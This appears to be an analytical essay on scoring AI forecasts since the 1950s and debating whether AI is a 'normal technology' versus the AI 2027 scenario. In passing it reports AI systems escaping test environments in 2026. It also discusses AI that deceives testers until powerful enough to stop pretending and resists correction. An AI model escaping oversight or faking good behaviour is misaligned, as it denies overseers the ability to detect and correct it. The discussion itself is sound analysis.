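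Now suppose a precaution costs 10 units and reduces a loss of 1,000 to a loss of 1. Paying for it every time brings the average cost to 11 units, compared with 50.95 without it, even though the money is wasted in 19 cases out of 20. The middle heuristic could therefore predict the most likely outcome very well and still lead to the wrong decision, which here is to skip the precaution.

In 1976, for example, the American government set aside $135 million for swine flu vaccines after 12 soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. According to Hansen and Tickner, the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial cost of a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of one was above about 7 percent. Officials had reason to think the chance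 was higher, because every new flu strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic.

The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign caused some deaths. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That might have kept much of the protection while avoiding most of the harm, though other officials feared that distribution would take too long. It was reasonable to be concerned about a pandemic, but that did not justify every response.

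Precautions can also create new dangers. In the 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. The regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. A precaution against a new technology may similarly delay its benefits or leave people exposed to an older danger, so any assessment of the precaution should include those losses.

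A large enough imagined loss can appear to justify any precaution, so its probability needs support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single figure for the chance of extinction can look more precise than it is unless its time horizon, assumptions and the outcome it refers to are clear. A short record without catastrophes can't establish that probability. Five safe technologies are compatible with a probability of either one in a million or 10 percent, and these justify very different amounts of spending. Choosing between them requires evidence about how the particular technology could fail.

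## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

People have long made forecasts about AI, and many can now be checked against what happened. Most are about capability, or what AI systems can do. Others are about diffusion, or how widely people use the systems, and about the effects on revenue, productivity, jobs and politics. Capability and effects need separate scores because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

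### The optimism of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person to arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

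People often cite this record as a reason to discount today's forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original statements and found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

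In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to explore the Moon for months, when it could barely manage straight corridors. Because the quotation is disputed and the article contains such errors, the forecast is best left out when scoring past predictions.

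A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50 years. Nobody had built such a system by 2022, so only the last group was right.

According to Muehlhauser, the failure stayed with the field, and after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

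### Capability forecasts since 2022

Forecasters in 2022 made the opposite mistake. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects in question and others "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate in earlier contests. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

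| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress exceeded what either group typically expected on all four, so the bracketing claim fails if each group counts as a camp. Some individuals probably expected more progress, so the most extreme forecasts might have bracketed the outcomes. A probability halfway between the groups' averages, about 17 percent, would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' average and less accurate than the experts'. The four results also depend on the same underlying progress in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than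 to four.

The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy also didn't correlate significantly with their views about the risk of human extinction. We therefore can't use the tournament to decide whether to trust the people who fear AI most or those who fear it least, even though the experts did better on AI progress.

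Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found smaller errors in forecasts of AI capability. It scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Because the respondents were unusually bullish, they can represent the camp that expects AI to have drastic effects. The position scores below use a linear scale, with no change as the assumed low forecast and the respondents' median as the high forecast.

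| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
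| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

On four of the five benchmarks, AI did at least as well as people with very high expectations had forecast. A forecast halfway between theirs and a doubter's would have been too low on all five. Forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. In the last two rows, which concern effects, the same forecasters' estimates were far too low for revenue and far too high for public opinion.

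### Named optimists and doubters

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. That June the institute's president said AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious on any of them.

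Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made by 277 experts that autumn. Their median forecast gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts took an outside view, noting that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. Those with high forecasts often relied on Hassabis's statement.

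In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running it through several checkers.

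Hassabis was a couple of months too early and named the wrong company, but he was far closer than the doubters. People still contributed to the later proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The expert panel's question will nevertheless almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so a proof had to be published by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule, although he gave 40 percent for 2030. His excellent score for 2027 will therefore reflect his knowledge of the rule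 rather than doubts about the mathematics.

The statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Within about a year, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

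A rival contest supports that verdict, with some reservations. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from luck, but four of those professionals outscored every individual bot. If bots count as having reached parity with professionals, Cowen was about right, and a compromise of roughly seven years was much too long.

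### What researchers expect now

Most forecasts in the large surveys of AI researchers are for dates that have not arrived, so they show how opinion has changed but can't yet be checked for accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI models largely drafted, describes the largest of these surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Some of the 69-year gap between the two medians reflects the expectation that employers will take time to adopt the technology. Some may come from the wording, since rephrasing a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

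More recent revisions point the same way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, in hours of human work, that an AI model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.

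On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question asks for the longest task achieved during the year, so the final answer can't be lower than that. The public's forecast was already too low, and results from the remaining seven-plus months could still exceed the other two forecasts.

### "What 2026 looks like" and "AI 2027"

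In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of "AI 2027", published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 looks like". Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander is Kokotajlo's colleague, so praise from critics carries more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject much of the thinking behind "AI 2027", call Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate".

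They also say that Kokotajlo's predictions about social effects were, overall, wrong even about the direction of change, and that he conceded this in a podcast discussion. For example, the essay had expected AI propaganda to reshape public debate. The newsletter Second Thoughts notes that one "AI 2027" author has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

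"AI 2027" gives enough figures for others to check. They usually measure the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If something expected to take nine months actually took twelve, the pace was 0.75. In autumn 2025 an outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged progress to be only about one month behind. A commenter replied that the August predictions were only four months away when the scenario appeared in April, so being a month late meant progress was 20 to 25 percent slower than predicted.

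AI Futures Project judged its own scenario, AI 2027, more harshly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was about 0.65 times as fast as forecast. The scenario had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. By the summer of 2026, the estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9 times the forecast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

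These estimates depend on what goes into the average. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the pace from 0.65 to 0.75, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. Much of the shortfall also came from the authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up software research. After writing the scenario, they lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the real world began further behind.

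If a doubter expected no progress at all, the outcome falls between the two forecasts. Their midpoint is then 0.5, or half the scenario's pace, which is more accurate than the scenario only if the true pace is below 0.75. The authors' gradings fall on both sides of 0.75. Real doubters expected some progress, which would raise the midpoint and help the heuristic.

The scenario did worse on politics. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power by mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of either in their update. The forecast of public concern had the largest numerical error, although the authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They also graded it before Coxon's resignation in September drew so much attention to the subject.

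The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made 69 predictions for the year ahead since 2018, and by its own count 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Forecasters who grade themselves can be lenient, but others can correct a published count. The hits amount to a success rate of 48 percent, which alone doesn't show whether the misses came from expecting too much or too little.

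### Famous proofs and ordinary work

The proofs of autumn 2026 would have seemed extreme to most of the experts surveyed a year earlier. Benchmark scores were also rising quickly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174, which was 5 points above an earlier record set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

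Yet the same models were unreliable at everyday research work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two roughly tie on the index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

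Models can get exact feedback on a proof from a proof checker, but research reports are harder to grade. Forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark scores, which also come from tasks with clear answers. Their record is therefore weaker evidence about whether AI can replace an employee, and Epoch AI's result is compatible with the view of doubters who expected AI to do well on tests but be awkward to use in practice.

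### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Revenue has exceeded forecasts more clearly than any other effect of AI. The combined revenue of the three companies in the 2025 survey was nearly twice what a very bullish group expected. Part of the error may have come from an outdated starting figure. But many of the forecasters seemed to expect revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only about $19 billion.

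At least one enthusiast's forecast was too high. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a rough projection of $100 billion a year in AI revenue. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) found that the real figure was lower, at about $60 billion on the most generous count made in March 2026. Revenue has grown since then, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI alone was at about $50 billion by the end of November. "AI 2027" had given its fictional leading company $55 billion for 2026.

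Revenue doesn't measure how much more the economy produces, and forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade once businesses had widely adopted it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated a total gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He measured output relative to both labour and capital, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

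Productivity grew 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, and adding the forecast gains to that rate gives about 1.57 and 3 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which put growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. That gives an interim score of 0.37, closer to the midpoint than to either camp's figure. A single year is weak evidence, because productivity growth often moves by a percentage point or more for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither forecast is due until the 2030s.

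The evidence on jobs is less settled. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

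The Canadian result suggests that some of the fall in youth employment has other causes, such as a weak economy. It doesn't refute the American result, since the two countries may differ and a national hiring figure could hide losses in a few occupations. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, its effect so far would be well above zero but far smaller than what Amodei warned could happen by 2030.

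### Capability and effects compared

| Measure | Low and high forecasts | Outcome | Bracketing claim | Midpoint claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1972 to adult human-level AI | 20 or less; more than 50 | More than 50 | At the edge, by the doubters' figure | Fails |
| Four AI results in the 2022 tournament | Typical expectations of superforecasters and experts | Higher than both | Overshoot | Fails |
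| First AI solution of a Millennium Prize Problem | Mid-2026 from Hassabis; "very far away" | September 2026 | Close to the enthusiast's edge, but the doubter gave no date | Fails for any date after early 2027 |
| Years until AI matches top forecasters | 1–2 from Cowen; 10–15 from Silver | About 1, if parity counts | At the edge, by Cowen's figure | Fails |
| Pace of "AI 2027" by mid-2026 | 0 (assumed) and 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Holds | Holds only below 0.75 |
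| AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion (no change) and $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Overshoot (2.27) | Fails |
| Public concern, end of 2025 | 0.45 percent (no change) and 2 percent | 0.625 percent | Holds (0.11) | Fails |
| US productivity growth | 1.57 and 3 percent a year | 2.1 percent in the latest year | Not due; inside so far (0.37) | Not due; holds so far |
| Entry-level white-collar jobs lost by 2030 | None (assumed) and half | Disputed | Not due | Not due |

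The middle heuristic has been more accurate about AI's effects than about its capabilities, with revenue as a large exception. Moderate expectations of capability were too high for the half-century after 1972 and mostly too low after 2022. Early figures on productivity and jobs look moderate. The no-extremes claim has also held so far, since AI has caused no civilisation-scale catastrophe and productivity growth of 2.1 percent is far from a lasting doubling of world growth.

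However, the better result for effects rests on forecasts that nobody can properly score yet. Many capability forecasts have reached their target dates, but the most important forecasts about effects won't do so for years. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought these systems to the general public, is only four years old.

A moderate effect can also be one that is still growing toward an extreme. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in one year and the contribution doubles every year. In the fourth year it adds 0.8 points, about halfway between Acemoglu's forecast and Goldman Sachs's, and in the sixth it adds 3.2 points, more than twice what Goldman Sachs expected. If the contribution instead stayed at 0.8 points, the heuristic would be right, but the figures for the first four years would be the same.

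## Whether advanced AI belongs with the earlier technologies

Earlier technologies can help show whether AI's effects will level off or keep growing, but only if AI shares whatever made those technologies' effects slow and survivable.

### The case for treating AI like other technologies

The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates stages that news about AI tends to merge. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products, and later reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

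In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan cites the example of factory electrification. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and routines around small motors on individual machines.

Many of the limits lie outside the technology, so a more capable system can't remove them. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because nobody could put unsafe cars on the roads to collect data. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet that never crashed would have to drive about 300 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

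Narayanan and Kapoor add in their guide that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when researchers develop it. A model that could run a power grid can't black out a city until somebody connects it to the grid. That gives companies, regulators and courts many chances to intervene, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about deployment than about the speed of development. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves its own design. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that he did not expect such AI to be an exception to the usual pattern.

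Their recent work focuses on one of these limits. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that does 20 tasks a day and gets 95 percent of them right still fails once a day on average. An employer needs to know whether that failure will be a clumsy sentence or a payment to the wrong account.

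In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls the spread of generative AI so far normal and even boring. In his account, a few enthusiasts try a new tool and show others what it can do. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious, and they stop using anything that doesn't help them. Vinsel also says scholars now know that generative AI tools are useful for historical research.

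Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe AI systems as oracles to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions. The label can cover even this, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal. But they also expect people to remain in control, and a chief executive who always follows the machine's advice has little control in practice.

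### The case against

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project responds that doctors didn't wait for hospitals to buy better tools, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

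Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys probably covered different doctors and used different questions. Still, a gap that large shows the two sides disagree about how much doctors use AI now, as well as about its future.

"AI 2027" treats AI companies, governments and armed forces as the adopters who matter most. Historians could take up AI as slowly as Vinsel describes while an AI company was using its best model to build the next one. The pace of public adoption therefore can't show whether AI will speed up AI research, which is the main reason "AI 2027" gives for expecting a break with the past.

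Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation is equally hard to build, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never exceeds two years. If each generation is twice as hard as the last, every one takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though research speeds up.

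*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes three similar possibilities for technology as a whole, depending on whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. It cites a 2020 estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. However, that estimate covers research done mostly by people, so it may not apply once machines do much of the work.

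In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. This is some direct evidence that a feedback loop exists, but a doubling could be the start of a runaway process or a single gain that soon levels off. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how much benchmark gains matter outside the test.

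A second difference is that AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that other technologies don't "think for themselves, or plot ways to escape", or build more powerful technologies.

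The supplement also responds to the charge that its authors are simply gloomy, saying they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. If so, the failures of earlier pessimists are a weaker reason to discount the authors' view of AI, though nobody has scored their own forecasts about those three technologies.

The escapes from test environments in summer 2026 show that AI systems can get past some barriers, but not that they could get past all of them. The escapes also weaken the claim that harm begins at deployment, since the developers were still testing the systems. But people found out about the escapes, and none caused a catastrophe.

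Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't look especially hard. Yudkowsky and Soares believe current methods give people very little influence over what an advanced system would try to achieve. Evidence from earlier technologies can't settle this disagreement, because people never had to control one that was looking for ways to escape.

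Another difference is that a company can duplicate a trained AI model as easily as any other file, whereas training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. If one copy learns to do a job, thousands more could soon do it, as long as there are enough computers to run them. Those copies would also share the original's faults, so one undetected flaw could appear in all of them at once.

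Ordinary software can also be copied cheaply, yet businesses took years to reorganise around it. Engineered bacteria copy themselves, which was one reason they alarmed biologists in 1974, but no epidemic followed. Cheap copying is a stronger reason to set AI apart from earlier technologies if the AI can work without supervision, because much of the delay with ordinary software came from the people who had to learn to use it.

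The last objection is that advanced AI could make mistakes that nobody can correct. Engineers and doctors made reactors and gene therapy safer by studying accidents, which was possible because the accidents left people alive and still in charge. If an AI system took control and resisted correction, its first serious failure would end this process of learning from accidents.

Weaker systems may fail visibly first, giving developers time to learn. The escapes from test environments could be early warnings of this kind. "AI 2027" instead describes an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both behave well during testing, developers can learn little from good behaviour about which one they have.

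### Choosing the reference class

Grouping AI with consumer technologies such as cameras and televisions gives a base rate close to zero for civilisation-scale catastrophe. Grouping it with the industrial revolution makes a civilisation-scale transformation look likely. World output per person rose by roughly half in the eight centuries before 1820 and more than tenfold in the two centuries after. If AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the outlook is worse. Neanderthals and many large animals disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, although researchers dispute how much humans contributed to their disappearance.

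Each of these choices biases the forecast. The industrial revolution is a single case, or one of two if we add the invention of farming. Historians call both revolutions because of how much they changed, so a reference class made up of such cases will always predict a revolution. The list of consumer technologies has the opposite bias, because a product that could destroy civilisation would not usually be sold to consumers.

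*Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, summarises a long-running argument about this. Robin Hanson thinks forecasters should look for similar past cases instead of visualising the future. Yudkowsky replies that the experiments behind this advice involved tasks nearly identical to ones people had done before. In one, students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, other students expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. Christmas shopping is much the same each year, but the invention of the internet isn't much like the invention of agriculture. When two people each think their own comparison is obvious, Yudkowsky sees no way for them to settle the disagreement.

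In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that people stop using the term and say exactly what they mean. Its meaning had spread from counting similar cases to other methods, such as extending a trend, drawing an analogy or deferring to experts. Evidence for one method doesn't automatically support another. Fox's figures for textbook teams are a good reason to count similar projects, but they don't show that a loose analogy between AI and electricity is reliable.

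Some people who welcome most new technology but fear AI reject "technology" as a category for forecasting. They call using it a bucket error, which means treating separate things as one because they share a label. Computer viruses and glucose monitors are both technologies, but knowing that viruses are harmful doesn't help predict the effects of glucose monitors. People also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons when they list the benefits of technology, which makes the category look safer than it is.

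One reply is that a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be useful. Most people think lying is usually wrong and want a good reason before making an exception. Similarly, someone can start from the view that technology is usually beneficial and let strong evidence about AI override it. This seems right, but the rule is then a starting point, and the conclusion about AI depends mostly on the evidence.

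The broadest class of technologies has the most cases, but many of the extra ones are like the bicycles and zip fasteners, which add no evidence about dangerous technologies. This is a problem for another reply, which is that we should use the broadest class because nobody has tested a human-level AI.

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over the future of AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They divide the disputants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate.

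Their examples show how badly trend-fitting can go wrong in either direction when the data don't determine which curve to use. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a supposed law of acceleration and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72 percent. Adoption has since reached about 92 percent in the United States.

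Fisher and Severini overstate how much more transformationalists have to prove when they say transformationalists must defend a position on all three questions. AI could transform society even if no one agreed that it was truly intelligent, and AI research could accelerate while most other technology did not. People who are confident the danger is small also need an argument, especially if they want others to do without precautions.

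### What would the middle be?

Someone applying the middle heuristic would expect an outcome between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of "AI 2027", if those are the two ends of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle position is surprisingly hard to construct, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. Combining pieces of each can produce what they call an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which would make a compromise between the two views one of the less likely outcomes.

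Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that their view is at one end of the range, since their expectations about AI's effect on work are towards the high end of what economists expect. They suggest that a reader looking for a moderate view may find that theirs already is one. Where the middle lies therefore depends on whether we compare "AI 2027" with their view or with the view that AI is mostly hype.

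The two sides found more agreement than they expected. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out their shared views. It defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be more or less a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

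They also expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but thought that in 2029 it might still fail to book a flight. Both sides wanted more transparency from AI companies and opposed giving current AI control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour.

One expectation they shared, that AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. If mathematics counts as science, the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 came close to being independent discoveries, although some were not the work of AI alone.

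The statement does contain figures that someone could average, but a compromise on the date wouldn't imply moderate effects. Three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, which puts strong AGI no earlier than about 2075. The midpoint between 2033 and 2075 is 2054, and AI could still cause a catastrophe then.

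Williams makes the related point that sceptics' best arguments suggest progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than in the most alarming forecasts, but don't show that AI will lead to a different outcome. On that view, a moderate outcome is mainly a delay, which would be valuable if people used the time to prepare.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject looking for a middle position altogether. In their supplement, they imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could write hundreds of stories in which this happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but nobody should conclude that the truth lies in between. They think a good future with superintelligence is similarly specific, and therefore unlikely unless something steers towards it.

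The purple whale example is a fair objection to counting stories, but it's less clear that it applies to AI. Companies steer their models towards behaviour that customers want, whereas nobody is breeding whales to be purple. If that steering keeps working as AI becomes more capable, a good outcome wouldn't be a coincidence. If it stops working, the comparison fits much better.

### Combining the record with evidence about AI

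We can use both the record of past technologies and arguments about AI. Suppose 20 comparable technologies have been developed without causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/22, or 4.5 percent, that the next one will cause such a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 21.

We then ask how much more likely the evidence would be if AI were heading for catastrophe than if it were not. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance of seeing models escape from test environments in the first case and 30 percent in the second. The evidence is three times likelier if catastrophe is coming, so we multiply the odds by three:

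3 / (3 + 21) = 12.5 percent

If the chance in the second case was only 9 percent, the evidence is ten times as likely in the first case, and the probability rises from 4.5 percent to 10 / (10 + 21), or about 32 percent. If that chance was 80 percent, because any powerful software gets past some barriers, the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely in the first case, and the probability rises to 5.1 percent.

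The table shows how the result changes with both inputs. The bottom row is for someone who thinks no earlier technology is comparable and therefore starts at 50 percent, the probability Laplace's rule gives when there are no cases.

| Comparable technologies without a catastrophe | Evidence one-third as likely if catastrophe is coming | No evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier | Evidence 10 times likelier |
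|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 33% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

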